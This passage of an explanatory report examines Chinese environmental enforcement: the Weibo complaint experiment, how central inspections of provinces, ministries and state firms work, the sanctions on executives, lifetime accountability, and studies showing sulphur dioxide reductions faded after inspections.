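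The Code bans falsifying monitoring data, including by interfering with sampling, substituting samples, altering monitoring conditions, sham monitoring, and tampering with or fabricating records. In September 2026, a month after the Code took effect, the ministry announced a campaign against fraudulent monitoring agencies. Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) gave no figures for the scale of the fraud, but reported that the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, still considered it a serious problem.

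The campaign has three stages: finding problems, correcting them and setting standards for routine work. In the first stage, agencies inspect themselves and list their own faults. An agency that has been inventing results has little reason to report itself, so this stage depends heavily on the spot checks the ministry has promised. The campaign targets the agencies more directly than the polluters who pay them, but Enviliance's *China Unveils 15th Five-Year Plan for Ecological Environmental Monitoring* (2026) reports that the government's new monitoring plan, published in July, will also tighten oversight of companies' own monitoring.

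### When complaints are public

A bureau can have accurate data and still not act. In 2019, a third of the plants with automatic monitors exceeded a pollution limit at least once, even though the bureau and the public could see the readings online. Buntaine and colleagues tested whether citizen complaints would change how bureaus responded.

Researchers randomly divided the 24,620 monitored plants into three groups, and volunteers filed complaints from May to December 2020. One-seventh of the plants received no complaints from the volunteers. When a plant in the second group, five-sevenths of the total, broke a limit, a volunteer complained privately to the bureau or the plant. For the remaining seventh, the volunteer posted a complaint with nearly the same wording on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau's account. Graduate students who did not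 know which group a plant was in checked each violation before any complaint was filed.

On an average day, about 0.94% of the plants in the comparison group broke a limit. Private complaints cut that rate by about 24%, and public ones by about 62%. Public complaints also cut the average concentration of sulphur dioxide by 12.2% and of organic water pollution by 3.7%, while the effect of private complaints on both was too small to distinguish from zero. Plants that cleaned up often cut their pollution to under 40% of the limit. This fits the researchers' observation, made while accompanying inspectors, that most large plants already had the equipment they needed but sometimes switched it off to save money.

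The bureaus could already see the readings, so the posts gave them little new information, but other people might now be watching too. For half the public complaints, the researchers paid a company to add about ten likes and shares. This made a bureau 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to investigate on site. Officials told the researchers that several bureau directors had lost their jobs because of unrest over pollution. In the journal version, Buntaine and colleagues (2024) conclude that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest.

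Bureaus did not seem to neglect other plants as a result. The researchers assigned 95% of plants to receive complaints in some cities and 70% in others. Plants without complaints did no worse in the 95% cities, and sulphur dioxide in the air there was 3.5% lower, though that estimate is only marginally significant. The air measurement is still useful because it does not come from the plants' own monitors. Plants criticised online had more reason to tamper with their monitors, but the researchers looked for signs of tampering and found none. They did not test whether the effect would last once such posts became routine.

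The public complaints also worked on state firms, with larger estimated effects than on private firms, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that local bureaus can never influence a state firm. But the study grouped all state firms together, from county heating plants to subsidiaries of Huaneng, and a bureau can confront a county heating plant much more easily than a Huaneng subsidiary.

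## How a central inspection works

A complaint on Weibo could push a local bureau to use its powers, but the bureau still answered to the mayor. Central inspections put pressure on the mayor and the mayor's superiors. A team sent in the name of the Party centre and the State Council spends about a month in a province. It gathers evidence of pollution and of officials who let it continue, and reports to Beijing.

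### Why Beijing turned to inspections

In 2013 Beijing had several weeks of hazardous air that became known as the "Airpocalypse". *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019) traces the inspections to growing concern that pollution was harming people's health and undermining confidence in the government. The environment ministry already sent officials to investigate major incidents, but it had little hold over the local leaders who protected polluters. Qin Tianbao, an environmental law scholar at Wuhan University, said in 2016 that the biggest problem in enforcement had been the difficulty of restraining local Party committees and governments (quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, 2021).

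China's rulers had long dealt with such problems by sending officials from the capital. Ming and Qing emperors sent imperial commissioners to the provinces, usually after a disaster. After 1949 the Communist Party adapted a Soviet method, the work team, in which central officials go to a locality to deal with an urgent problem such as corruption or poor sanitation, often bypassing the levels of government in between. Chinese media have compared the environmental inspectors to imperial commissioners. The inspection teams are also organised much like the ones that run the Party's anti-corruption campaign.

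Scholars call this style of government "campaign enforcement", in which the authorities concentrate inspections and penalties on one problem for a limited time. It suits a government that has too few trusted inspectors to watch every city all year. Its weakness is that everyone knows the campaign will end. Karplus and Wu compare the inspections with speed cameras that the police moved around Belgian roads. Drivers can easily slow down, and a camera catches nearly everyone who speeds past it. But sulphur-removal equipment is expensive for a power station to run, and the station may not get caught if it stops.

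A campaign's lasting effect therefore depends on why people broke the rules. If Linshan's manager didn't know how to run the equipment, inspectors could teach him, and the station would stay clean after they left. If he had switched it off to save 15 million yuan a year, he would have the same reason to switch it off again. Karplus and Wu's measurements at coal-fired power stations fit the second explanation better.

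A high-level Party commission on reform proposed the inspections on 1 July 2015, and the first team went to Hebei that December. Hebei is a centre of heavy industry next to Beijing, and its smoke was making the capital's air worse.

### From the first notice to the return visit

Most of the procedure comes from *中央生态环境保护督察工作规定*, the rules that the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in June 2019. Suppose a team is about to visit Linshan's province.

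Preparation starts about two months before an inspection. The organisers ask central departments what they know about the province, make preliminary checks, choose the team and train it. Most members come from the environment ministry's regional bureaus, and outside experts join when needed. Members must stay out of inspections that involve their home region or their own official duties.

Provinces get little warning of an inspection. Karplus and Wu asked officials and plant operators in Hubei and Shandong when they had learned of theirs. None had known more than six weeks ahead, and most had heard only a few days before the team arrived, which is still plenty of time for a plant to turn on its filters. The inquiry was informal, and other provinces may have learned earlier.

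The inspection team begins by hearing reports from the province's leaders and interviewing them one by one. It may copy files and meeting minutes, sit in on meetings, question individual officials, and visit cities and counties. This would make it harder for local officials to tidy up the paperwork. If Linshan's mayor once told the bureau chief in a meeting to leave the power station alone, the minutes may still record it.

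Inspectors also visit sites unannounced. On ordinary visits by senior officials, local officials accompany them and can steer them away from problems. Ma Jun, who runs the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, told Carbon Brief that inspection teams go into villages without local officials, and compared their work to investigative journalism. He also said a team could mobilise local enforcement staff in the middle of the night without notice.

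The public can write to the team or phone it. Xinhua reported that the phone lines for the regular inspections of October 2026 were open from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. every day. Suppose a Linshan resident reports that the power station releases soot at night. Because the 2019 rules bar the team from handling the specific problems of the places it inspects, it passes the complaint to the local government, which must investigate and respond.

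The complaint may therefore end up with the same bureau that ignored it the year before. This time the bureau has to answer, and the inspectors can check its answer on the spot. According to Ma, residents had often complained repeatedly about a polluter to no effect until a team arrived. But complaints are a poor guide to pollution people can't see. Karplus and Wu found that residents were no more likely to complain about power stations with more sulphur dioxide in the air around them.

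Some local officials have responded to inspections by shutting everything down. For a mayor with a month to show results, closing every workshop in a district is quicker than finding out which ones break the law, and the workshops can reopen once the team has gone. This punishes firms that had complied and leaves the others with the same equipment as before. The 2019 rules made blanket shutdowns a disciplinary offence. Even so, in October 2026 the office that runs the inspections wrote to the provinces and ministries it was about to inspect. Xinhua reported that the letter banned emergency closures and told them to allow enough time to fix problems.

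After leaving, the team writes its report and exchanges views on it with the provincial government. The exchange can catch mistakes, but it also lets the governor argue for softer wording before the country's leaders read the report. A leading group of senior officials then considers the report and sends it to the Party centre and the State Council. Once they approve it, the team presents the findings to the province. As an added safeguard, regulations issued in 2025 require the team to keep a working file on each problem it reports and a separate group to review the report, according to an official's interview with Xinhua.

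The province must then write a rectification plan, which sets out how it will fix each problem. Karplus and Wu report that cities had 30 days to submit their plans in the first round. Article 29 of the Code requires the plan to specify who will fix each problem, the target, the deadline, the main measures and who will confirm the work is done. The entry for Linshan's station might require the operator to repair its sulphur equipment by the following June and the provincial bureau to confirm the repair.

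Under the 2019 rules, the authorities should publish the main findings, the plan, its progress and the punishment of officials "according to relevant requirements". This wording leaves them room to withhold information.

Some provinces then get a return visit, known in Chinese as "looking back". Teams went back to 20 provinces in two batches after the first round, according to Huanqiu, a state-run news site. Inspectors on these visits look for work that officials reported as finished but did only on paper. The organisers can also spot-check a province, summon its officials or order a special inspection of a single problem.

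In principle, each province gets one regular inspection in every five-year term of the Party's Central Committee. Officials in Linshan's province can therefore expect a regular team to be there about one month in sixty.

### What gives a team its authority

The head of Linshan's environmental bureau is a division chief and would struggle to get a meeting with the chair of the group that owns the power station. The head of an inspection team, by contrast, must be a serving or recently retired leader of provincial or ministerial rank, and the deputy head is a serving leader of the environment ministry. The team can therefore question a governor or the chair of a central state firm more or less as an equal. Beijing appoints team heads for one inspection at a time, which gives them less chance to form ties with the people they inspect.

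A team's findings also go through the leading group to the Party centre, whereas the district officials in Shanxi had to appeal level by level about their two power companies. In 2019 the leading group included the Party's organisation department, the national audit office and the top prosecutors' office. The 2025 regulations put the group under the Politburo and its Standing Committee. In a feature for Xinhua, Gao and Huang (2022) wrote that Xi Jinping personally reviews every inspection plan, report and rectification plan. Outsiders can't check this, but a governor who believes it has good reason to take the team seriously.

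The organisation department also uses the findings when it appraises, promotes and dismisses officials. If the team finds that officials neglected their duties, it prepares case files for the Party's disciplinary body, the organisation department, SASAC's Party committee or the inspected government itself. Ran Ran, a political scientist at Renmin University, told Carbon Brief that officials' appraisals used to cover environmental performance, but failing had no clear effect on promotion. Now, she said, officials who miss environmental targets could lose their careers.

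The inspections also reach Party committees. Chang Jiwen, a researcher at a State Council think tank, argued in 2018 that putting pressure on the government alone rarely worked. His argument makes sense in Linshan, where the Party secretary outranks the mayor. If the secretary has told the mayor to protect the station, disciplining only the mayor leaves the secretary in place.

The inspectors cannot fine or close the station themselves. They may not announce a personal view on what should happen to it, and must refer important findings to their superiors. Local governments and bureaus impose the fines, so inspections work only if local leaders fear Beijing more than they value the station.

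A governor who can't dismiss the team's head may try to win him over. Discipline rules posted for the 2020 inspection of Beijing barred team members from receiving private visitors and from attending gatherings of people from their home area, former classmates or old army comrades. Under the 2019 rules, inspectors can be disciplined for missing a serious problem they should have found. This gives them a reason to search thoroughly, though it could also push them to report minor faults as serious ones.

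### From one province to the ministries

Central inspections have taken place in three rounds. The first ran from the Hebei trial to late 2017 and covered all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China. The organisers had not made clear at the start that there would be a second round, but one began in 2019, and its last report went to Inner Mongolia on 2 June 2022. The third began in November 2023. Xinhua's *China launches new batch of environmental inspections* (2026) reported that teams went to seven more provincial-level regions that May, including Guangdong and Xinjiang. By August every province had had its third inspection.

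New inspection regulations have replaced those of 2019, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out new regulations on eco-environmental protection inspections* (2025).

| Year | Document | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Trial scheme | Created teams to inspect provinces and the cities below them |
| 2019 | Party and government rules | Added ministries and central state firms, and fixed the five-year cycle |
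| 2025 | Regulations replacing the 2019 rules | Named the environment ministry as a target, and added an independent review of reports and a chapter on rectification |
| 2026 | Ecological and Environmental Code | Gave central and provincial inspections a basis in the new national code |

The Code has only two short articles on inspections, and leaves the punishment of officials to other state rules. Provinces also run their own inspections, which cover cities, provincial departments and provincial state firms. A provincial team is more likely than one from Beijing to inspect Linshan's bus company or a provincial steelworks.

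The 2019 change matters most for state-owned industry, because officials in Beijing had protected central state firms too. Aiqun Yu of Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks coal plants, told Carbon Brief that powerful ministries such as the National Development and Reform Commission took part in the inspection groups until June 2019. They then left the groups and could be inspected themselves.

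Inspectors spent about four months on the National Energy Administration, which approves and supervises China's energy projects and comes under the commission. They published their report on 29 January 2021. They found that the administration had failed to control the expansion of coal power in the regions with the strictest air-pollution rules, and wrote that "those that should not be built are built". Between 2013 and 2017 it had approved plans for 22 coal-mining projects before receiving the comments on their environmental impact assessments. Eleven of the projects still had no assessment.

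The inspectors also criticised the agency for delaying a regulation on power stations that factories build for their own use. Such stations are often dirtier than those that supply the grid. Two of the country's 14 long-distance transmission corridors were carrying less than 1% renewable electricity.

Besides pollution, the report described a deterioration in the agency's "political ecology". Yang Fuqiang, an adviser at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, took this to mean corruption. Two former heads of the agency had received life sentences. Yang thought corruption helped explain why Beijing chose to inspect this agency, so the case may be weaker evidence that Beijing would confront an energy regulator with a clean record.

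An inspection of the energy agency can address decisions that a visit to Linshan cannot. If the agency approves too many coal-fired stations, a local inspector can only make each one run its filters. The agency had 30 working days to report to the Party centre and the State Council on how it would fix the problems. The inspectors could embarrass the agency, but they could not keep the leaders focused on coal. After that year's electricity shortages, preventing blackouts became more urgent, and central power companies kept investing in coal.

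Inspectors then used the same team structure for other ministries. Three days after the energy report, they published one on the national forestry and grassland agency. In October 2026, two teams began month-long inspections of the housing and agriculture ministries. Three special teams spent about two weeks in seven provinces looking at pollution in caves, sinkholes and valleys. Unlike the regular teams, the special teams did not take complaints from the public.

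On 16 November, Xinhua carried the environment ministry's announcement that all five teams had finished their on-site work. It gave no specific findings on either ministry. Those should come after the report has been through the leading group and the Party centre.

The 2025 regulations also allow inspections of the environment ministry. Under the 2019 rules, that ministry housed the inspection office and supplied each team's deputy head and most of its members. An inspection of the ministry would need people from elsewhere to be convincingly independent.

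### What the official totals count

Karplus and Wu report that inspectors handled more than 135,000 complaints in the first round. The authorities punished over 29,000 companies, fined them 1.4 billion yuan in total and detained 1,527 people. They also held almost 18,000 officials accountable. Karplus and Wu are independent researchers, but only the government could have counted these things, so the totals are in effect official.

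The fines were small. The 1.4 billion yuan total averages about 48,000 yuan for each of the 29,000 companies, roughly half of what Anqing fined Sinopec in 2013 and about 13 minutes of sales at Linshan's station. The amounts varied widely, and some companies may have paid nothing but had to close. Even so, the fines can't have frightened large firms much. Local leaders more likely took notice because of the 18,000 officials.

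That figure also needs care, because being "held accountable" can mean anything from a reprimand to prosecution, and the total does not distinguish a village official from a vice-governor. Provinces could produce a high number by disciplining mostly junior staff while protecting the people who made the decisions. Beijing seems to know this, as it warned in its October 2026 letter against punishing officials indiscriminately or instead of fixing the problem.

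Xinhua reported the totals that the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, gave for the whole programme at a press conference in August 2026: three rounds covering every province, 349 published cases, 6,475 rectification tasks and 380,000 complaints passed on for handling. That is about 67 tasks per visit, if all of them went to provinces. Fewer than four cases per visit became public, and the organisers chose them as typical examples, so, like the violation records, they are not a random sample of pollution. Huang's totals also leave out how many tasks were finished and how many of those stayed finished.

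By 15 November 2026, the teams inspecting the two ministries had received 607 valid complaints. After merging duplicates, they passed on 382, and the ministries had closed 249 of these fully or "for the current stage", a completion rate of about 65% within a month. The ministries under inspection closed the complaints themselves, and the pollution may not yet have stopped where a complaint was closed only for the current stage.

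## Inspecting central state firms and punishing their executives

In the first round of central inspections, a team in Linshan's province could question the governor about the power station, but the group that owned the station was not one of the team's targets. The second round added central state firms. In July 2019 teams began month-long inspections of the chemicals group ChemChina and the metals group Minmetals, and by the end of 2025 they had inspected 18 groups.

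| Inspection began | Central state firms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | ChemChina, Minmetals |
| September 2020 | Chinalco (parent of the aluminium producer Chalco), China National Building Material |
| August 2021 | China Nonferrous Metal Mining, China National Gold |
| October 2024 | CNPC, Sinopec, Sinochem, China National Chemical Engineering |
| May 2025 | Huaneng, Datang, State Power Investment |
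| November 2025 | Huadian, China Energy Investment, Ansteel, Baowu Steel, China Coal |

The third round opened in November 2023 with five provinces and no central firm (Xinhua, *China launches fresh round of environmental inspections*, 2023). Its third batch included the four oil and chemical groups (Xinhua, *China kicks off fresh round of environmental inspections*, 2024). The power groups inspected in May 2025 were in the first batch under the new inspection regulations (Xinhua, *China launches first environmental inspections under new regulations*, 2025), and People's Daily named the five coal, power and steel groups that November. Xinhua and other official outlets named no central firm among the targets of the 2026 batches.

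Inspectors visited none of the six firms with the longest records in Eaton and Kostka's database until October 2024, then visited all six within about thirteen months (Guodian is now part of China Energy Investment). Beijing may have wanted to practise on smaller groups first, or it may have hesitated to disturb power companies after the electricity shortages of 2021. Inspectors have not visited more than 80 central groups, though many of those run phone networks, airlines or trading houses and burn little coal.

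### Fines that head office never saw

The 2019 inspections found that local bureaus had been punishing ChemChina's plants for years, which older complaints about central firms had missed. According to *2 SOEs rebuked for poor efforts on environment* (Hou, 2020), inspectors counted 287 penalties against 65 of its subsidiaries since 2013, including 40 against a single company. The subsidiaries had hidden all but 36 of the penalties from headquarters, which had done nothing about the problems. The article, published in the state newspaper China Daily, relays the environment ministry's account.

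The bureaus did fine ChemChina's companies, but the fines never reached anyone whose opinion mattered to a plant manager. One company in Shenyang, in the north-east, refused to pay nine penalties totalling 2.2 million yuan and tried to pass the punishment to a third party. Lack of money can't have been the reason, since ChemChina had spent over 3 billion yuan on more than 900 environmental projects since 2017. Inspectors also found that five of its companies were making substandard diesel and had sold over 800,000 tonnes of it in 2018 alone.

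The 287 penalties also cast doubt on the older records. In the 13 years that Eaton and Kostka's database covers, no firm outside the top six had more than 181 violations. The two counts are not directly comparable, because some of ChemChina's penalties came after the database ends in 2016, and bureaus fined more readily from 2015. Still, a gap that wide suggests that the database missed many cases.

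Ma Jun of the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs told Hou that such high-ranking inspectors could help overcome the obstacles that a firm's central status creates for local regulators. Three cases give some idea of how far they did.

### From finding to sanction

Teams visiting the provinces in the first round of inspections had already exposed problems at Minmetals plants. In 2019, inspectors found that the group had made little effort since 2017 to look into those problems. Its companies had received more than 120 penalties in 11 provinces since 2015. One subsidiary left the environment out of its performance appraisals and rewarded mines that did excessive damage.

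Minmetals had also made false claims of progress. Caixin's *China Names and Shames Metals Behemoth for Environmental Violations* (2020) reports that Minmetals told officials it had "rectified" breaches at a tungsten company in central China, while people living nearby were still complaining about foul-smelling gas and large piles of hazardous waste.

The group's sulphur dioxide figures were worse. Between 2016 and 2018, 8,508 tonnes, or about 95% of its reported reduction, came from one subsidiary giving up its controlling stake in a zinc company. The zinc company presumably kept emitting, but the group no longer counted its emissions. All the group's other plants together accounted for the remaining 450 tonnes or so. Linshan's group could also lower its reported emissions by selling the power station, and would then look cleaner in any appraisal that scores the group's total.

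The ministry published these findings in May 2020 and the punishments in November 2021, 28 months after the inspection began. *Inspection uncovers SOE violations* (Hou 2021) reports that dozens of Minmetals executives were punished but does not name them.

The Chinalco case moved faster and named individuals. Inspectors spent a month with the group in September 2020 and criticised Baotou Aluminum, a subsidiary in Inner Mongolia that residents had often complained about. It had dumped waste residue illegally and had not installed the equipment needed to collect its exhaust gases. Authorities had penalised it 126 times since 2013, about once every three weeks, and it had evidently come to treat fines as a cost of production.

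Fourteen months after the inspection, the ministry announced that 77 people at Chinalco had been held to account, 18 of them senior executives. Baotou Aluminum's Party chief, who was also its executive director, lost his post. The general manager received a demerit, and two deputy general managers received major demerits and moved to other jobs. It is unclear why the deputies received harsher penalties than the general manager.

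Jinchangyu, a subsidiary of China National Gold, had been mining illegally on a large scale since 2013. When the local authorities stopped approving new open-pit mines in 2016, it kept digging and described the work as risk control at existing mines. Between then and 2020 it extracted more than 2.8 million tonnes of ore without permission. The pit is about 470 metres across and 140 metres deep on average, with a volume of roughly 24 million cubic metres, so local officials can hardly have failed to notice it.

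*Firms punished for damaging environment* (Hou, 2023) reports that 50 people at China National Gold faced punishment. The Party chief, the general manager and a former deputy general manager of its subsidiary Jinchangyu each received a demerit. Other subsidiaries had encroached on nature reserves and grassland. *Top China Metals Companies Busted for Breaking Environmental Pledges* (Caixin, 2021) reports that one mining company occupied about 1,634 hectares of grassland in Inner Mongolia.

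### How far up the punishments went

Formal sanctions for officials range from a warning, through demerits and demotion, to dismissal. By that scale, a few plant managers were punished severely in the published cases, and the corporate groups mildly.

| Group | People punished | Most senior person named | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChemChina | 47 | General manager of a subsidiary | Dismissal and expulsion from the Party |
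| Minmetals | "Dozens" | None | Unknown |
| Chinalco | 77 | Party chief of a subsidiary | Dismissal |
| China Nonferrous | 95 | A deputy general manager of the group | Warning |
| China National Gold | 50 | Party chief of a subsidiary | Demerit |

The expelled ChemChina manager ran a chemical company in Guizhou that dumped polluted residue at a landfill with no seepage barrier, then falsely claimed to have fixed the problem.

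China Nonferrous is the only group whose own leaders appear in the published sanctions. Its subsidiary Daye had a waste pond 800 metres from the Yangtze, and rain washed polluted water from it into the river. Local authorities had summoned Daye or sent it notices seven times since 2017, and it had responded only for show. Daye's Party chief lost his Party post and was demoted. SASAC then sent a work group to investigate the parent and held six of the parent's leading officials accountable. It summoned everyone who had headed the parent since 2015 and gave warnings to one serving and one former deputy general manager.

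None of these accounts names a group chair as having been formally sanctioned. A summons from SASAC is unpleasant and may affect a career, but it doesn't remove anyone from their job. At the fifty or so highest-ranking groups, where the Party's central organisation department fills the top posts, SASAC would probably have needed approval from above to do even what it did at China Nonferrous.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. The people who dumped the residue and dug the pit worked at the subsidiaries, and ChemChina's headquarters hadn't heard about most of its penalties. But a chair who never hears about penalties has little reason to set up a system that reports them. The inspectors blamed China Nonferrous for failing to find and correct Daye's long-standing violations, yet 29 of the 95 people punished were punished over Daye.

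The totals mix senior and junior people, as they do for the officials punished in the provinces. The ministry counted over 150 punished "executives" at central firms by late 2021. That figure seems to include all 77 people punished at Chinalco, only 18 of whom were senior. Some of the rest may have been supervisors who carried out orders.

The three power groups whose inspections began in May 2025 had received their findings by September. Li reported that, besides the falsified monitoring data, inspectors criticised some of the firms for incomplete environmental management, weak control of energy use and delays in retiring outdated equipment. The groups had 45 working days to send Beijing a plan to fix these problems. In the earlier cases, punishments were published 14 to 28 months after an inspection began. On that timetable, the names of those punished at the power groups would be published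 between mid-2026 and autumn 2027.

### What investors made of the inspections

Share prices offer a check on these official accounts, because investors lose money if they misjudge how much an inspection will hurt a firm. *Does Targeted Environmental Regulation have Governance Effectiveness?* (Mao, Shi and Li, 2025) studies central state firms listed on China's mainland stock exchanges from 2018 to 2022. It uses an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the market's movement. If the market rises 1% on the day and a share that usually matches it falls 1%, the share's abnormal return is −2%.

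Mao and colleagues found significantly negative returns around the dates inspections were announced. The reaction was strongest for firms that polluted heavily, used a lot of energy, or lacked an environmental certificate. Investors apparently expected the inspections to cost these companies money through fines, new equipment or lost output, which suggests that not everyone saw central firms as untouchable.

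The fall in share prices is weaker evidence than it sounds. Inspections of central firms began on only three occasions in those years, so other news in the same few days could have moved many of the shares at once. The fall also reflects what investors expected, and investors in 2019 had never seen a central firm inspected and may have overestimated the effect.

Mao and colleagues also found that inspected firms later invested more in environmental protection and used resources more efficiently. The effect was stronger in companies that their parent group controlled tightly, and in those whose executives also held posts elsewhere in the group. This would fit with pressure coming down from headquarters, where the inspectors had gone. But firms can buy equipment without running it.

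### Answerable for life

Inspectors visit a firm perhaps once every several years. Since 2016, a permanent scheme has also made state-firm executives accountable for bad decisions, even after they leave the job.

From 2008, SASAC rules held managers of central firms responsible for losing state assets. In August 2016 the State Council's general office introduced "lifetime accountability" for major decisions, to apply at every level of state ownership by 2020. The scheme covers nine areas, including purchasing and sales, risk management and control of the group, and it distinguishes people who made a decision from those who supervised them or led the organisation. Sanctions include public criticism, pay cuts, suspension, dismissal and bans from the industry. SASAC set up two bureaus to run it. Central firms came under detailed rules in August 2018, and by 2021 all 31 provinces and 135 cities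 had their own versions.

The scheme's purpose is to protect the state's money, and pollution comes into it only indirectly. Suppose Linshan's manager switches off the sulphur equipment, saves 15 million yuan a year and moves to a better job on the strength of the profits. Under the old arrangement, a later fine or clean-up bill would land on the successor. Now investigators could trace the loss to the person who caused it. In the standard economic account of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker, a manager will break the rule if

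personal gain > chance of being caught × personal cost

Lifetime accountability raises both the chance of being caught, because there is more time to catch the manager, and the penalty, because the manager can lose a career. This effect is doubtful for ordinary pollution, since a fine of 500,000 yuan is a trivial loss of state assets. Most recorded breaches by central firms have been of this ordinary kind.

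In a preprint, *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China*, Liu, Chen and Xu (2025) tested whether the scheme worked anyway. Their sample was 6,718 firm-years (one company in one year) from listed companies in heavily polluting industries between 2013 and 2021. They counted a company as a violator in any year in which an environmental authority punished it, which happened in 4.8% of firm-years. Using difference-in-differences, they compared the change in violations at firms after the scheme reached them with the change at firms it had not reached. The yearly chance of a recorded violation was 2.8 percentage points lower under the scheme.

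That would be a fall of more than half from the average of 4.8%. But the average seems to include many private companies, because only 17% of the firm-years were under the scheme, even though every province had adopted it by 2021. State firms may have started from a higher rate, which would make the proportional fall smaller.

The estimated size of the effect also depends heavily on the method. When Liu and colleagues used a newer method that avoids comparing late adopters with early ones, the estimated fall was 12.5 points, over four times the main estimate and more than twice the sample's average rate. They call the two results consistent, but the results agree on little except that violations fell.

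The year-by-year estimates below are more informative. Each compares the gap between firms under the scheme and other firms with the same gap in the year before the scheme began.

| Timing | Change in the chance of a recorded violation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Three or more years before | −3.7 (not significant) |
| Two years before | −2.7 (not significant) |
| Year before | 0 (baseline) |
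| Year the scheme began | −3.9 (not significant) |
| One year after | −4.6 |
| Two years after | −5.2 |
| Three or more years after | −7.6 |

Liu and colleagues read the insignificant early figures as a sign that the two groups had been moving together. The figures also suggest that the year before the scheme was unusually bad for state firms. Compared with three or more years before the scheme, the chance of a violation was only about 1 percentage point lower one year after it began, and about 4 points lower after three years or more. Part of the headline fall may therefore be a return to normal.

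For central firms, the bad year would be 2017, when the first round of inspections was reaching its last provinces and bureaus were under pressure to punish. All central firms entered the scheme in 2018, so none remained outside it for comparison. The environmental protection tax also began that January, and Liu and colleagues cite research finding that it reduced violations. Eighteen months later, inspectors began on ChemChina and Minmetals. The comparison removes the effect of changes that affect every company equally, but the inspections of central firms targeted state firms specifically. When Liu and colleagues assigned random starting years a thousand times, the effect disappeared, as it should, but that test can't separate the scheme's effect from that of other changes in 2018 or 2019.

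The local state firms are more informative, since provinces and cities adopted the scheme at different times. But in 2018 and 2019 many provinces were also moving their county environmental bureaus under city control, which could have changed enforcement. Liu and colleagues controlled for shocks to a whole industry in a given year, such as a bad year for steel. To rule out a change in one province's enforcement, they would also have needed to compare state and private firms within the same province and year.

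They also looked for the reasons behind the fall in violations, and found that firms under the scheme had better internal controls, filed about 10% more green patents and spent more on environmental protection. The spending estimate implies that investment more than tripled, which is hard to believe, and it is based on 1,222 firm-years. The fall was concentrated in companies whose largest shareholder held a relatively small stake, and in regions with weaker legal institutions. It was not significant where the largest shareholder had a bigger stake, as a state group often does in its subsidiary. Mao and colleagues, by contrast, found that inspections had more effect where the parent was strong. Both findings can be right if inspectors work through the parent, while personal liability makes up for a parent that isn't paying attention.

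The estimates also cover only recorded violations, so part of the fall may have come from authorities finding or publishing fewer breaches. Lifelong liability gives managers a stronger reason to run the filters, but also to keep breaches off the record. Before inspectors arrived in 2019, ChemChina's subsidiaries were hiding penalties from their own headquarters. In 2025, seven years after the scheme reached the big power groups, inspection teams went there and still found falsified monitoring data.

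## Whether the clean-up lasts after inspectors leave

The first round of central inspections is the best test of whether the clean-up lasts, because teams reached different provinces at different times between December 2015 and September 2017. Economists could therefore compare places where inspectors had just arrived with places they had not yet reached. Most of this research finds that the air got cleaner while the inspectors were there and that much of the improvement faded within months.

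### Comparing plants before, during and after a visit

Karplus and Wu studied 973 coal-fired power plants in 89 cities across six provinces, including Hebei, Shanxi and Guangdong. About a third belonged to central or provincial state firms, a sixth to city or county ones, and nearly half to private owners. For each plant, they used weekly sulphur dioxide readings from the nearest public air-monitoring station between May 2014 and May 2018, rather than chimney readings, which covered very few of the plants when the inspections began and which plants can falsify. In Henan, the province where they compared the two sources, the two sets of readings rose and fell closely together.

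The method fails if Beijing sent teams first to places where pollution was about to fall anyway. Karplus and Wu argue that it did not, because every province got a visit whatever its record, each batch mixed regions, and the organisers told local officials only a few days before the team arrived. The batches still differed, for example in the population density of their cities, so Karplus and Wu gave more weight to uninspected plants that resembled the inspected ones in ownership, local income and earlier pollution.

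They then used difference-in-differences. Suppose the air near Linshan's station contains 30 micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre before the inspection and 21 during it, a fall of 30%. Near similar stations in provinces without inspectors, the reading drops from 30 to 27 over the same weeks because the weather is windier. Linshan's reading would presumably have dropped to 27 without inspectors too, so the method attributes only the drop from 27 to 21, or 22%, to the inspection.

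Two or more of the 973 plants often shared a monitoring station, so the data are coarser than separate readings for each plant would be. Chinese cities had about five stations each, which would make about 445 across the 89 cities. The station nearest a power plant also picks up sulphur from other nearby sources, such as steelworks.

The comparison group is also a problem because it includes cities that inspectors had already left. Teams finished the third batch of provinces in late May 2017 and began the fourth in early August. If pollution was still climbing back in the third batch that August, the clean-up in the fourth would look larger than it was. Karplus and Wu believe the comparison instead understates the clean-up, because cities already inspected seemed to clean up a little again whenever teams went elsewhere. Either is possible, so the estimates may be somewhat too high or too low.

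### How much pollution came back

The table shows the 2019 working paper's estimates as an index, with sulphur dioxide 7 to 12 weeks before the team's arrival set at 100. Karplus and Wu report that it fell by 25% to 27% during inspections, but these are logarithmic changes, which equal 22% to 24% in ordinary percentages.

| Period | Sulphur dioxide near the plant |
|---|---|
| 7 to 12 weeks before arrival | 100 |
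| Last 6 weeks before arrival | 95 |
| During the inspection | 78 |
| First 12 weeks after | 84 |
| Next 12 weeks | 91 |
| Weeks 24 to 36 after | 103 (no clear difference from 100) |

Pollution took about six months to return to its old level. Karplus and Wu say about two months in one version of their paper and two to three in another, but these shorter figures fit their simple graph of city averages better than their estimates for power plants.

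The journal article, *Dynamic responses of SO2 pollution to China's environmental inspections* (Karplus and Wu, 2023), gives a wider range. Sulphur dioxide was 25% to 52% lower during inspections, then reverted by 54% to 62%. The reversion figures make most sense as shares of the initial fall. In the working paper, pollution was about 25% lower during the inspection and about 12% lower on average over the following 24 weeks, both in logarithms, so 54% of the fall had been reversed.

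Suppose a plant's sulphur dioxide level is 100 before the inspection. If it falls by 25% to 75 and then regains 54% of the lost 25 points, it ends up at about 88. If it falls by 52% to 48 and regains 62% of the lost 52 points, it ends up at about 80. If the 54% in the first example were read as a 54% increase in pollution, the level would rise from 75 to about 115, well above where it started.

The published reversion of just over half may be an average over the months after the visit, as it is in the working paper. If so, the whole fall could have disappeared by the end of those months, so the figure doesn't show that the rest of the inspection's effect lasted.

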